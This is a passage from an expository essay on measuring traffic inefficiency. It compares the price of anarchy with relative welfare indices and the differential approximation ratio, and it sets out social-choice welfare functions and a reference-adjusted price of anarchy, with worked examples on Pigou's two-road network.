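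When the only outcomes are the equilibrium and the optimum, setting the optimum to 0 and the equilibrium to 1 gives (1, 0) for both Pigou's roads and England's motorways. If zeros are arbitrary, no formula that uses only these two totals can distinguish a network that wastes a quarter of its drivers' time from one that wastes almost none. The standard price of anarchy is such a formula, so it has to take the zero as given.

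A planner who doesn't want to do that needs a third outcome. In the reference-adjusted price of anarchy, this is a reference cost from which savings are measured, such as the cost at which a traveller would rather not travel. Two older measures, one from transport economics and one from computer science, also have the required form.

### The share of the possible gain

Economists who study tolls usually can't assume a toll on every road, so they ask how much an incomplete scheme achieves. Verhoef, Nijkamp and Rietveld's *Second-best congestion pricing* (1996) examined the "relative efficiency" of charging on one of two roads while the other stays free. Verhoef (2000), in *Second-Best Congestion Pricing in General Networks*, calls the measure an index of relative welfare improvement and uses it for larger networks:

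(welfare with the scheme − welfare without tolls) ÷ (welfare with the best tolls − welfare without tolls).

Welfare here means the value of all trips to the people who make them, minus the cost of those trips. The best tolls charge drivers their external cost on every road. A scheme with no effect scores 0, the best tolls score 1, and a harmful scheme scores below 0.

On Pigou's roads with a fixed number of trips, only the costs matter. A toll worth T hours on the narrow road leaves a share 1 − T of the drivers there and saves an average of T(1 − T) hours per driver. The largest possible saving is 1/4 hour, so the index is 4T(1 − T). A toll worth 15 minutes, half the ideal one, achieves 75 per cent of the possible gain. Adding a nine-hour access road before the two roads does not change this percentage.

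Verhoef computed the index for a simplified network that stands for the morning peak around a city like Amsterdam.

| Scheme | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One fee for every trip, whatever its route | 0.88 |
| Toll on all lanes of both highways into the city | 0.80 |
| One toll for everyone entering the city | 0.78 |
| Charge for public parking only | 0.38 |
| Toll on three lanes out of four on both highways | 0.07 |
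| Toll on one lane out of four on both highways | 0.01 |

The last two schemes do badly because drivers move to the free lanes and clog them. Verhoef thought their scores were too low, since his model gave everyone the same value of time. Verhoef and Small (1999), in *Product Differentiation on Roads*, had used a spread of values from a survey of Dutch commuters. They found that a toll on one lane in four achieved 23 per cent of the possible gain, about nine times what a model with identical drivers predicted. They also found that tolls set by a private owner of the whole network to earn as much as possible score −2.6, meaning that they reduce welfare by 2.6 times the amount that the best tolls would add.

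Their network included a stretch of road that all drivers shared. As they made this stretch longer, keeping the free-flow time of the whole trip constant, the score for tolling one lane in four fell from 0.29 with no shared stretch to 0.16 when it was as long as the parallel part, and 0.08 when it was three times as long. This is consistent with the invariance of the index because the shared stretch, unlike Pigou's access road, gets congested. Its travel time therefore depends on the tolls, and the best tolls save time there that a toll on one lane can't.

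Moving the zero point of the cost scale does not affect the index, but changing the unit separately for each traveller can. Suppose a number-plate rule sends half of each of the two classes to each of Pigou's roads. Average time falls from 60 minutes to 45, the lowest possible, so the index in minutes is 1. In money, the average cost falls from 2 to 1.5, but the lowest possible is 1.25, so the index is 2/3.

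The index also can't replace the price of anarchy. It uses the equilibrium without tolls as its starting point, so that equilibrium scores 0 on every network where tolls could help. A scheme can also score high while saving very little time. One that achieved half the possible gain on England's main roads would score 0.5 and save about 67 hours out of 87,797 on a weekday morning.

### Between the worst solution and the best

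Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they judged algorithms that find good but not perfect solutions to problems too hard to solve exactly. The usual score is the cost of the algorithm's solution divided by the lowest possible cost. *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems* raises difficulties with scoring by percentage error, and looks for functions with the properties that a proper measure should have. The differential approximation ratio, which Ausiello and Paschos (2005), in *Differential approximation*, trace back to 1977, uses the worst possible solution as the third outcome:

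(worst cost − cost found) ÷ (worst cost − best cost).

The differential approximation ratio gives the best solution a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. In *Asymptotic differential approximation ratio*, Demange and Paschos (1999) made it their key requirement that the score stay the same when a constant is added to the objective or its unit changes. They describe an algorithm that scores 1 − e as being, to an extent e, "like the most stupid algorithm".

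One of their examples, packing items into as few bins as possible, is similar to Pigou's access road. Adding items that each fill a whole bin makes the task no harder, since each takes a bin of its own. Suppose there are ten items, at most two fit in a bin, and someone uses 6 bins where 5 would do. The usual ratio is 6/5 = 1.2. The worst packing uses ten bins, so the differential ratio is (10 − 6)/(10 − 5) = 0.8. Adding 20 full-size items lowers the usual ratio to 26/25 = 1.04 but leaves the differential ratio at (30 − 26)/(30 − 25) = 0.8.

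The differential ratio also treats costs and savings alike. One problem is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line between points. The points left out form the largest set in which no two are joined, so solving this problem also solves the problem of finding that largest set. In a network of 100 points where the smallest set has 50, an algorithm that finds a set of 60 uses 1.2 times the minimum, but it leaves out 40 points where 50 were possible, or 0.8 of the maximum. A standard method for the first problem guarantees at most twice the minimum number of points, so here it could return all 100 and leave out none. For both problems, the differential ratio is 0.8 for the set of 60 and 0 for the set of 100.

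The choice of measure can change which problems look hard. By the usual ratio, it is almost impossible to approximate well the problem of colouring a network's points with as few colours as possible so that joined points always differ. By the differential ratio, Ausiello and Paschos report a fast method that always achieves at least 289/360, or about 0.8.

They also report a proof by Demange and Paschos that a score computed only from the values of the solution found and the best one cannot stay the same both when a constant is added to every value and when the unit changes. This limitation, which also applies to the price of anarchy, was found earlier and for a different purpose.

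On Pigou's roads, the worst plan sends everyone down the same road, for an average of 60 minutes. The equilibrium also takes 60, so its differential ratio is 0. Hassin and Khuller (2001) object in *z-Approximations* that when the worst solution costs at most some fixed multiple of the best, a guarantee of that multiple may allow the worst. On these two roads, a guarantee of staying within 4/3 of the optimum rules out no traffic pattern. If the wide road instead takes 1/2 + y/2 hours when a share y of drivers use it, equilibrium trips take 40 minutes, the best average is 37.5 and the worst is 60. The differential ratio is then (60 − 40)/(60 − 37.5), or 0.89.

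But the worst pattern is a poor benchmark for traffic, because it makes the score depend on an outcome that no driver or planner would choose. If Pigou's pair gained a third road that always takes four hours, nobody would use it at equilibrium or at the optimum, yet the worst average would rise to 240 minutes and the equilibrium's score would rise from 0 to (240 − 60)/(240 − 45) = 0.92. Ausiello and Paschos point out that finding the worst solution can also be as hard as finding the best, as in the travelling salesman problem. They mention a variant that replaces the worst solution with a chosen reference value, but the score then changes with the value chosen.

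### When the zero is real

The simplest reply to the invariance argument is that travel time, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius, has a true zero, and an hour is the same length for everyone. Shilov and colleagues (2025) accept this when delays themselves are the costs. They consider it natural to compare delays fully across people because everyone has 24 hours in a day. On that view, one can't add an arbitrary constant to a driver's time, and a ratio of total hours is as sound as a ratio of lengths.

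Drivers also really spend the time on the access road. When that road takes nine hours, better routing saves them 15 minutes out of ten hours, or 2.5 per cent, and the ratio of 1.026 describes that correctly. A planner with a limited budget may need exactly this information, because cutting the access time by 5 per cent would save everyone 27 minutes, nearly twice as much as perfect routing. A report that a toll achieves 75 per cent of the possible gain from rerouting would not show this.

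So the disagreement is partly about what "inefficiency" means. If it means waste as a share of everything people spend, as with the fuel efficiency of an engine, the access time belongs in the total. If it means how badly drivers choose among their options, time that no choice affects is irrelevant. The second meaning is closer to what "anarchy" suggests, but neither is a mistake.

Time has a true zero, but a planner still has to choose where a trip begins. One may count from the motorway junction and another from the driver's front door. On the roads in the first table, they could report ratios of 1.333 and 1.143 for the same drivers making the same choices. Ratios for two cities are comparable only if both models start trips at the same point. The loss of 15 minutes per driver doesn't depend on the starting point, because a difference between totals requires an agreed unit but not an agreed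 zero, so a planner can report the loss in minutes next to the ratio.

The reply is weaker for costs other than time, because comfort and safety have no obvious zero. Money has no obvious zero either once the model compares people who pay tolls. Shilov and colleagues note that such models usually leave out disposable income, which would enter as a separate constant for each traveller. Even for time, a real zero does not determine how to weigh one person's minutes against another's.

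## Which welfare functions fit which comparisons between travellers

A welfare function combines all travellers' costs or savings into one number. It might add up the costs, take only the longest trip, or multiply everyone's savings together. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, links each rule to the comparisons between people that a planner is willing to make. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, and Shilov and colleagues (2025) restate the theory's results for engineers who run shared systems such as roads and power grids.

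### Three conditions on a ranking

Suppose a planner wants a method for ranking all possible traffic patterns from best to worst, based on every traveller's cost in each. The theory starts from three conditions, or axioms, that the method should meet.

The Pareto principle requires that if every traveller has a lower cost in one pattern than in another, the first pattern ranks higher. Ranking patterns by inequality violates even this mild requirement. Suppose one plan gives two drivers trips of 60 and 120 minutes, and another gives both of them trips of 180 minutes. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount, is 1/6 for the first plan and 0 for the second. A planner who minimised the Gini index would choose the second plan, which makes each driver's trip at least an hour longer.

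Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two patterns to depend only on the travellers' costs in those two patterns. Hall and colleagues give a rule that violates this requirement by dividing each person's cost by the range of costs that person faces across all the options, then adding up the results. Suppose Ann's trip takes 20 minutes and Bob's 40 under plan 1, the reverse under plan 2, and both take 30 under plan 3. Each person's range is 20 minutes, so plans 1 and 2 tie with a score of 3. If a new estimate puts plan 3 at 10 minutes for Ann and 80 for Bob, the ranges become 30 and 60 minutes. Plan 1 then beats plan 2 with a lower score, 4/3 against 5/3, although the travellers' costs under those two plans have not changed.

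The third axiom, continuity, requires that a tiny change in costs never reverse a strict ranking. A planner who ranked every pattern with a trip over 60 minutes below every pattern without one would violate this axiom, because a one-second timing error could move a pattern from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

Many planners would also require the welfare function to be anonymous, which means that swapping two travellers' costs leaves welfare unchanged. The theory holds without this condition, and a planner who gives ambulances priority would reject it.

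Together, the first three axioms imply that the ranking depends only on the list of individual costs in each pattern. Suppose first that two patterns have identical lists. If everyone's cost in one of them fell by the same amount, however small, the Pareto principle would rank that pattern higher. By continuity, it is at least as good as the other even with no reduction. The same argument applies with the patterns swapped, so they tie. Now suppose patterns A and C have one list of costs, and B and D have another. A ties with C and B ties with D, so A ranks above B exactly when C ranks above D. By independence, costs in other patterns don't affect this.

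Economists call this position welfarism. It lets a planner replace the ranking with a single continuous function of the costs. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits the basic result to two 1977 papers, one by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers and one by Amartya Sen. Kevin Roberts derived a continuous function in 1980, and Hammond (2021), the published version of the 1996 note, corrects the continuity condition Roberts used.

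### Four levels of comparison

The axioms leave the form of the welfare function open, but the level of comparability narrows it down. This level specifies how the planner could rewrite travellers' costs without losing relevant information. Sets of costs that carry the same information must lead to the same ranking. The main results come from Sen, from d'Aspremont and Gevers, and from Roberts's 1980 paper.

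| What the planner can compare between people | Rewriting that must not change the ranking | A statement that keeps its meaning | Welfare functions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cardinal non-comparability) | A separate unit and zero for each person | A new lane saves Ann twice as much as a new signal | One person's cost alone, or weighted Nash welfare with a reference outcome |
| Gains and losses (cardinal unit comparability) | One unit for all, a separate zero for each person | Ann gains more than Bob loses | Weighted sums |
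| Levels only (ordinal level comparability) | Any common stretching that keeps the order | Ann is worse off than Bob | The cost at a fixed rank, or max-min with an equity axiom |
| Levels, gains and losses (cardinal full comparability) | One unit and one zero for all | Both statements about Ann and Bob | Average cost plus a term for inequality |

In the second row, the planner can compare minutes gained and lost but not how well off people are, and this leads to weighted sums. Each person's zero is arbitrary, so the planner can set it so that any chosen pattern costs everybody 0. Only the changes from one pattern to another can therefore matter. If two lists of changes are each an improvement, making both in turn is also an improvement. With continuity, this puts all improvements on one side of a flat boundary, so the planner is comparing weighted sums of changes. The Pareto principle rules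 out negative weights, and anonymity makes the weights equal. Total cost is therefore the only anonymous measure for this planner.

When each person's costs are in separate units, changing one person's unit can change which option a weighted sum favours, as tripling one player's payoffs did in the two-player game above. The only exception is a sum that gives one person all the weight, so the planner must follow that person's costs alone. Anonymity, which requires treating everyone alike, excludes that rule too, so no rule remains. Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that a similar impossibility holds when preferences only rank the options. Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help if those strengths can't be compared between people.

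When each traveller's cost has its own arbitrary zero and unit, a planner can still rank outcomes by comparing them with one fixed traffic pattern that is worse for everyone. Each traveller's saving is the cost in that reference pattern minus the actual cost, so the arbitrary zero cancels and only the separate units remain. Taking logarithms turns a change of unit into a change of zero, because the logarithm of 3s is the logarithm of s plus a constant. The argument for weighted sums then applies to the logarithms of savings. Maximising a weighted sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of savings, each raised to the power of its weight. This is weighted Nash welfare, named after John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. The weights can stand for priority or for the number of people in a class.

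When only levels are comparable, Shilov and colleagues (2025) give max-min as the result and mention in a footnote that it needs a mild equity argument. Hall and colleagues state that without this argument, the planner can rank travellers from best off to worst off and judge a pattern by the cost at any fixed place in that ranking, such as the median or even the shortest trip. To single out the longest trip, one must assume that narrowing the gap between a better-off and a worse-off traveller never makes matters worse, provided their order stays the same and no one else is affected. John Rawls gave the best-known moral defence of putting the worst-off first.

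With full comparability, the planner can mix efficiency and equality. One admissible function is

average cost + γ × (highest cost − average cost),

where γ lies between 0, which gives the average alone, and 1, which gives the highest cost alone. Consider again the two roads that take x hours and 1/2 + y/2 hours, where trips last 40 minutes at equilibrium and 30 or 45 at the system optimum. The function is lowest when the narrow road's share is 1/2 + γ/(6(1 − γ)), until that share reaches 2/3 at γ = 1/2. At γ = 1/4, for example, the share is 0.556 and the trips take 33 and 43 minutes. From γ = 1/2 upwards, the equilibrium is the best pattern, and a planner who cares that much about the longest trip can't improve on selfish routing.

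### Inequality aversion

A reference outcome also widens the choice for a planner who has a common unit. Separate zeros drop out of the savings, and the only rewriting left multiplies all savings by the same number. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* gives the resulting welfare function as

Σ wᵢ × sᵢ^(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ),

where sᵢ is traveller i's saving and wᵢ is a positive weight. When ρ = 1, the formula becomes Σ wᵢ × ln sᵢ. The number ρ, which is at least 0, is the planner's inequality aversion. An extra minute saved counts 2^ρ times as much for someone who saves 10 minutes as for someone who saves 20. At ρ = 0 the two count equally, and the planner maximises the sum of savings, which amounts to minimising total cost. At ρ = 1 the ranking is that of Nash welfare. As ρ grows without limit, the planner attends only to the smallest saving, which is max-min welfare.

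The axioms and the common unit alone don't determine this family. For example, the average saving multiplied by one minus the Gini index also keeps its ranking when all savings double, but it isn't in the family. To exclude it, one could add the axiom that travellers whose savings are the same in two patterns should not affect how those patterns rank.

Suppose every driver on Pigou's roads has a reference cost of two hours. Drivers on the wide road save 1 hour and those on the narrow road save 2 − x. The table gives the welfare optimum, the pattern with the highest welfare, for several values of ρ.

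| Inequality aversion ρ | Share of traffic on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Average minutes, all travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 0.500 | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| 1 (Nash) | 0.545 | 32.7 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 35.1 | 45.4 |
| 5 | 0.678 | 40.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 0.953 | 57.2 | 57.3 |

As ρ rises, the planner gives more weight to the people who spend an hour on the wide road and moves more of them to the narrow one, even though this slows everyone already there. The welfare optimum therefore moves closer to the equilibrium. Moderate aversion lengthens the average trip only slightly, and even at ρ = 5 it is less than 2 minutes above the minimum. The numbers depend on the two-hour reference, and a higher reference would bring them closer to the first row.

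Max-min ranks these patterns equally, because on Pigou's roads someone always travels for an hour. A planner could break the tie by comparing the second-longest trip, then the third, and so on. With 1,000 drivers, this method puts 999 on the narrow road and one on the wide road, which saves 999 of them 3.6 seconds each compared with the equilibrium. The method violates continuity, since a tiny change in the longest trip can outweigh large differences in all the others.

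### Eighty commuters

Shilov and colleagues (2025) apply the levels of comparison to 80 commuters. Forty long-distance commuters drive from one origin through a second to the destination, and forty short-distance commuters start at the second origin. Both groups share a fast link and a slow one on the last part of the trip.

If the planner can compare travellers' gains and losses but not their levels of welfare, the planner minimises total delay, and who uses the fast link doesn't matter. If levels are comparable too, the planner can add a multiple of the longest delay to the total. Long-distance commuters then get priority on the fast link to compensate for their delay on the first part of the trip. If neither is comparable, Shilov and colleagues take the uncontrolled equilibrium as the reference outcome, because it would continue if negotiations over a new policy failed. The planner then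 maximises the product of the commuters' savings relative to that outcome, and each commuter uses the fast link half the time.

Suppose, for example, that half the drivers spend an hour on an access road before reaching Pigou's roads, so that at equilibrium they travel for 120 minutes and the others for 60. In all three patterns below, half the traffic uses the narrow road and the average trip takes 75 minutes.

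| Who uses the narrow road | Long-distance average (minutes) | Short-distance average (minutes) | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance drivers | 90 | 60 | A planner who can compare levels |
| Short-distance drivers | 120 | 30 | Only a planner who looks at the total and is indifferent |
| Everyone, on alternate days | 105 | 45 | A planner who multiplies savings from the equilibrium |

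Maximizing the product of drivers' savings relative to the equilibrium requires them to alternate between the roads. A driver who takes the wide road every day saves nothing, which makes the product zero. If everyone alternates, each driver saves 15 minutes a day on average.

The groups might be treated as non-comparable because long-distance commuters may have accepted a longer drive in return for a larger house. If so, the first hour of their drive isn't a hardship that other drivers should make up for. This argument doesn't apply to someone who moved far out because they couldn't afford anything nearer, and a planner can't distinguish the two cases from travel times.

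A planner who has travellers take turns must also decide whether to apply the welfare function to each round separately or to costs accumulated over time. In an example by Hall and colleagues, a controller assigns a task to two people, twice. Giving the task to one person costs that person 10, and splitting it costs each of them 8. If the controller adds up the higher cost from each round, splitting is better, with a total of 16 against 20. If the controller looks at the higher of the two people's accumulated costs, taking turns is better, with 10 against 16. The same choice arises on Pigou's roads without the access road. A planner who applies max-min to each day's trips gains nothing by rerouting, because someone always takes an hour. A planner who applies it to averages over many days would have travellers alternate, which cuts everyone's average trip from 60 minutes to 45.

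### When free time has diminishing value

A planner might accept adding up wellbeing across people and still reject total cost as the measure, if a minute matters more to someone with little free time. *A Microeconomic Interpretation for the System Optimal Traffic Assignment Problem*, by De Grange, Muñoz and Troncoso, examines this case for identical travellers who all have the same amount of time. Each traveller's wellbeing rises with the free time left after the trip, but each extra minute adds less. Welfare is the sum of everyone's wellbeing.

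In one numerical example, 100 travellers each have 200 units of time and choose between two roads. The trip takes 100 units plus one for each user on road A, and 120 units plus five for each user on road B. Each traveller's wellbeing is g^0.3 ÷ 0.3, where g is the free time left after the trip.

| | Users of A | Users of B | Time on A | Time on B | Total cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
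| Equilibrium | 86.7 | 13.3 | 186.7 | 186.7 | 18,666.7 | 725.0 |
| System optimum | 85 | 15 | 185 | 195 | 18,650 | 719.5 |

Compared with the equilibrium, the system optimum cuts total cost by 16.7 but lowers welfare by 5.5. Eighty-five travellers each gain 1.7 units of free time on top of the 13.3 they had. The other 15 each lose 8.3 units and keep only 5, and their loss of welfare outweighs the others' gain. Welfare is highest between the equilibrium and the system optimum, at about 725.9, with 13.9 travellers on road B.

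The reversal depends on free time being scarce. When de Grange and colleagues lower the fixed part of road A's time from 100 to 50, trips at equilibrium take 145 units of time and leave 55 free. Welfare is then higher at the system optimum (1,115.1) than at equilibrium (1,109.1).

The ranking can't reverse on Pigou's roads, because nobody's trip is longer at the optimum. On the pair where the optimum saves half the drivers 10 minutes and adds 5 minutes to the other half's trips, this wellbeing function puts the equilibrium ahead only if drivers have less than about 47 minutes for a 40-minute trip. The reversal could matter for people who must fit the trip into a short gap, such as between the end of a shift and a nursery's closing time.

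De Grange and colleagues' welfare function is the formula for inequality aversion with ρ = 0.7 and the time available as the reference cost. But inequality aversion is a planner's judgement about fairness between people, while diminishing value is a claim about how each person experiences time, which could in principle be tested with surveys or observed behaviour. De Grange and colleagues expect drivers to resist the welfare-maximising pattern less than the system optimum, because those on the slower road sacrifice less.

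### How well the premises hold

The case for non-comparability rests on expected-utility theory, which doesn't fix the unit or zero of each person's utility scale. Shilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that Nash welfare is the natural default for games. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a different result from the same theory. He showed that if society also obeys expected-utility theory, and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights determine how one person's utility counts against another's, but the theory doesn't supply them.

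Travel time can be measured publicly, unlike a person's utility. Hall and colleagues argue that this is an advantage, because people can misreport their preferences to get a better route, and regulators often have to use criteria that others can verify. They also propose that a measured stand-in is good enough if it always produces the same ranking as the true costs. Minutes pass this test for Nash welfare on untolled roads, even if the planner doesn't know anyone's value of time, because changing one person's unit doesn't affect which product is largest. For a sum of costs, minutes pass only if everyone values time equally. With tolls, minutes fail for Nash welfare too, because the planner needs each person's value of time to put tolls and minutes on one scale.

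Nash welfare still requires the planner to compare travellers. With equal weights, raising one traveller's saving from 10 minutes to 11 offsets cutting another's from 100 to about 91, because equal proportional changes count equally. The planner is in effect treating a one-minute gain for the first traveller as equal to a nine-minute loss for the second, which needs a justification just as counting all minutes equally does.

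The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, like Nash welfare, can be used when costs are not comparable between people. It gives everyone the same fraction of the distance between two reference points, a fallback and the best that person could get. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, recommend it for deciding which households must cut their solar output when the grid is full.

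Kalai and Smorodinsky object to Nash welfare because a wider set of options can leave someone worse off under it. Suppose a planner can save two groups of travellers 15 minutes each, save either group alone 20 minutes, or choose any mixture of these plans. Nash welfare and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both pick 15 minutes each. A new link then makes it possible to save the first group 20 minutes and the second 14. Nash welfare picks this plan because it raises the product of the two savings from 225 to 280, so the second group loses a minute, although neither group's best possible saving has changed. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both groups save about 15.4 minutes. However, the rule satisfies only a weaker form of independence, because its ranking also depends on the best outcome for each person.

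Full comparability still rules out some views about fairness. Under its formula, adding an hour to everybody's trip never changes the ranking, so a planner can't hold that a 10-minute gap between two drivers matters more when both have long trips than when both have short ones. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, critically reviews the method he helped develop and concludes that its rules must ignore a range of distributional issues, even when levels and differences are both comparable.

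Sen's objection is to welfarism itself. In a 1979 paper he described two situations involving the same two people, each with the same utility in both. In one, the well-fed person must give up some food to the hungry one. In the other, the hungry person gets no food but is allowed to torture the well-fed one, and enjoys it. Welfarism requires a planner to rank the two situations equally, and Sen thought this leaves out something that matters morally. On the roads, the same list of delays could arise because the city closed a street outside a school, or because police stopped drivers of one ethnic group. No function of travel times can distinguish these cases. Roberts adds that the Pareto principle is not the only reason it is hard to combine such facts with utilities in one rule.

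## The price of anarchy measured in savings

A welfare function picks out the best traffic pattern, but a planner may also want to know how far the equilibrium falls short of it. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* turns the shortfall into a ratio by counting savings from a reference cost. Suppose traveller i has a reference cost rᵢ and bears a cost cᵢ. The saving is sᵢ = rᵢ − cᵢ, and a welfare function W combines everyone's savings. The reference-adjusted price of anarchy is

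highest W of any traffic pattern ÷ lowest W of any equilibrium.

Larger savings are better, unlike larger costs, so the optimum goes in the numerator and the ratio is still at least 1. The paper measures savings relative to the reservation cost. Every saving is therefore positive, because anyone whose trip cost more than that would stay at home.

The word "lowest" matters for cars and trucks, which can have more than one equilibrium, with different travel times. When travellers differ only in their value of time and travel times strictly rise with traffic, every equilibrium has the same link flows, so each traveller saves the same amount in all of them.

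### Why the ratio is invariant

Suppose an analyst rewrites traveller i's costs as aᵢ × cᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ positive, and rewrites the reference cost in the same way. The new saving is

(aᵢ × rᵢ + bᵢ) − (aᵢ × cᵢ + bᵢ) = aᵢ × sᵢ.

The shift bᵢ no longer appears. If all travellers share one factor a, the average saving, the geometric mean of the savings and the smallest saving are all multiplied by a in every traffic pattern. The best pattern is therefore still the best. The equilibrium is also the same, because each traveller ranks the routes as before, so a cancels from the ratio.

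If the factors differ between travellers, only the geometric mean leaves the price of anarchy unchanged. For n travellers, the geometric mean is multiplied by the nth root of a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ, which is the same in every traffic pattern and so cancels from the ratio. An average or a minimum has no such common factor.

The proof needs the reference cost to change along with the other costs. If each driver on Pigou's roads has a reference cost of 2 hours, drivers save 1 hour at equilibrium and an average of 1.25 hours at the system optimum, so the ratio for total savings is 1.25. Adding a half-hour access road in front of both roads leaves the savings and the ratio unchanged if the reference cost rises to 2.5 hours. If the reference cost stays at 2 hours, drivers save 0.5 hours at equilibrium and an average of 0.75 hours at the optimum, and the ratio rises to 1.5.

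Whether the reference should rise with the travel times depends on why they rose. If an analyst has only started counting a stretch of road that was always there, the reference should include that stretch too, which leaves the ratio unchanged. If the city has lengthened everyone's trip and drivers still refuse to travel for more than 2 hours, the reference should stay the same, and the ratio should change because drivers are now closer to giving up.

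### Converting from the standard ratio

When the welfare function is a plain sum, three totals are enough to compute the ratio. Let R be the total of all reference costs, E the total cost at equilibrium and O the total cost at the system optimum. The pattern with the highest total saving is the system optimum, so the ratio is

(R − O) ÷ (R − E) = 1 + (E − O) ÷ (R − E).

The standard price of anarchy has the same form, E ÷ O = 1 + (E − O) ÷ O. It divides the loss, E − O, by the total cost at the optimum, whereas the new ratio divides the same loss by travellers' total saving at equilibrium. The new ratio is therefore larger exactly when R − E is less than O, that is, when R is less than E + O.

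On Pigou's roads, with traffic of 1, E is 1 hour and O is 3/4 of an hour, so the two ratios are equal when R = 1.75.

| Reference cost (hours) | Average saving at equilibrium (minutes) | Average saving at the optimum (minutes) | Ratio of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 26 |
| 1.25 | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 1.75 | 45 | 60 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 60 | 75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 540 | 555 | 1.03 |

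Better routing saves drivers another 15 minutes in every row. If they were about to give up on the trip, this saving multiplies their benefit from it many times. If they would have put up with a ten-hour trip, it adds 3 per cent to their benefit. The ratio increases without limit as R approaches E and falls towards 1 as R grows.

The theorems about worst cases therefore need an extra condition. No finite limit holds for all networks with straight-line travel times, because a reference cost just above the equilibrium cost can produce any ratio at all. But suppose that the total reference cost is k times the total cost at equilibrium. Selfish routing with identical travellers wastes at most a share β of the equilibrium total, where β is 1/4 for straight-line functions and 0.535 for BPR roads, so

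ratio ≤ 1 + β ÷ (k − 1).

For k = 2 the limits are 1.25 and 1.535, and Pigou's roads reach 1.25. For k = 1.1 the limits are 3.5 and 6.35.

England's main roads can look less efficient by this measure than by the standard one. Roocroft and colleagues computed that optimal routing would save 135 hours a morning. If drivers would tolerate twice their present travel time, the ratio is 1.0015, almost exactly the standard one. If they would tolerate only 5 per cent more than their present time, their total saving at equilibrium is about 4,390 hours and the ratio is 1.03.

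### Two classes and three optima

As before, half the travellers on Pigou's roads value an hour at 1 and the other half at 3. Everyone's reference cost is 2 hours of their own time, or 2 in money for the low-value class and 6 for the high-value class. At equilibrium everyone spends an hour on the narrow road, so a low-value traveller saves 1 and a high-value traveller saves 3. The table shows the optimum for three welfare functions, applied to the average saving of each class in money.

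| Welfare function | Who uses the narrow road at the optimum | Low-value class saves | High-value class saves | Welfare at the optimum | Welfare at equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (average) | The high-value class | 1 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 2 | 1.375 |
| Nash (geometric mean) | Half of each class | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.17 | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| Max-min (smallest) | The low-value class | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

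In all three optima, half the traffic takes each road and the average trip takes 45 minutes. They differ only in who gets the 30-minute trips. The utilitarian planner gives them to the travellers who would pay most for them. The Nash planner counts proportional gains, so valuing time more gives a class no advantage, and the two classes share the faster road equally. The max-min planner maximises the smallest saving in money, which belongs to the low-value class, and so gives that class all the 30-minute trips.

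In that last result, every traveller saves exactly one hour at equilibrium, and the low-value class is worse off only because each of its hours converts into less money. If the planner counts hours instead, the max-min optimum splits the road evenly between the classes and the max-min ratio is 1.25. The utilitarian ratio also falls to 1.25. Only the Nash ratio is the same in hours and in money, as the proof above implies.

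The utilitarian ratio is 1.375, lower than the 1.6 for costs in money, because the average reference cost (4) is greater than the sum of the average costs at equilibrium and at the optimum (3.25).

Measuring savings instead of costs also removes the most extreme result. When one traveller in a hundred valued time highly and the rest hardly at all, the price of anarchy in money was close to 100. If the reference is 2 hours of each traveller's own time, the average cost is about 2 at the reference, 1 at equilibrium and 0.01 at the optimum, so the ratio of savings is about 1.99. The ratio can't exceed 2 here, however extreme the preferences, because even perfect routing can't reduce the cost below zero.

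### A ranking does not fix a ratio

The product of the two classes' savings ranks all traffic patterns in the same order as the geometric mean, because the geometric mean is the square root of the product. The ratios differ, however. The product is 4.69 at the Nash optimum and 3 at equilibrium, a ratio of 1.56, while the geometric mean gives a ratio of 1.25.

If each of 80 commuters saved 25 per cent more, the geometric mean of their savings would be 1.25 times as high, but the plain product would be about 57 million times as high. This gap grows with the number of people, so only the geometric mean can be compared between a village and a city.

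The papers that propose the measure don't settle this choice. Shilov and colleagues (2026) define Nash welfare with exponents that add up to 1, which makes it a geometric mean. Their definition gives 3/2 for their two-player game, but they report 9/4, which is a ratio of plain products. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* describes a geometric mean weighted by demand, but the product in its formula includes each class's total saving only once, whatever the size of the class. The class sizes then cancel from the ratio, so a class of ten people counts as much as a class of ten thousand.

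This changes the ranking as well as the ratio. Suppose a plan raises the savings of business travellers, a tenth of all drivers, by 20 per cent and cuts everyone else's by 10 per cent. The plain product of the class averages rises by 8 per cent, but the geometric mean weighted by class size falls by 7 per cent.

At ρ = 1 the formula for inequality aversion adds up the logarithms of savings, which causes a different problem, because the ratio of two such logarithms depends on the unit of time. In the example, each class saves an hour on average at equilibrium and 1.25 hours at the Nash optimum. In minutes, the ratio of the optimum to the equilibrium is ln 75 ÷ ln 60 = 1.05. In days it is 0.93, which would make the equilibrium look better than the optimum, and in hours it is undefined because ln 1 = 0. The difference between the logarithms is ln 1.25 in every unit, and taking its exponential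 gives the ratio of the savings, 1.25.

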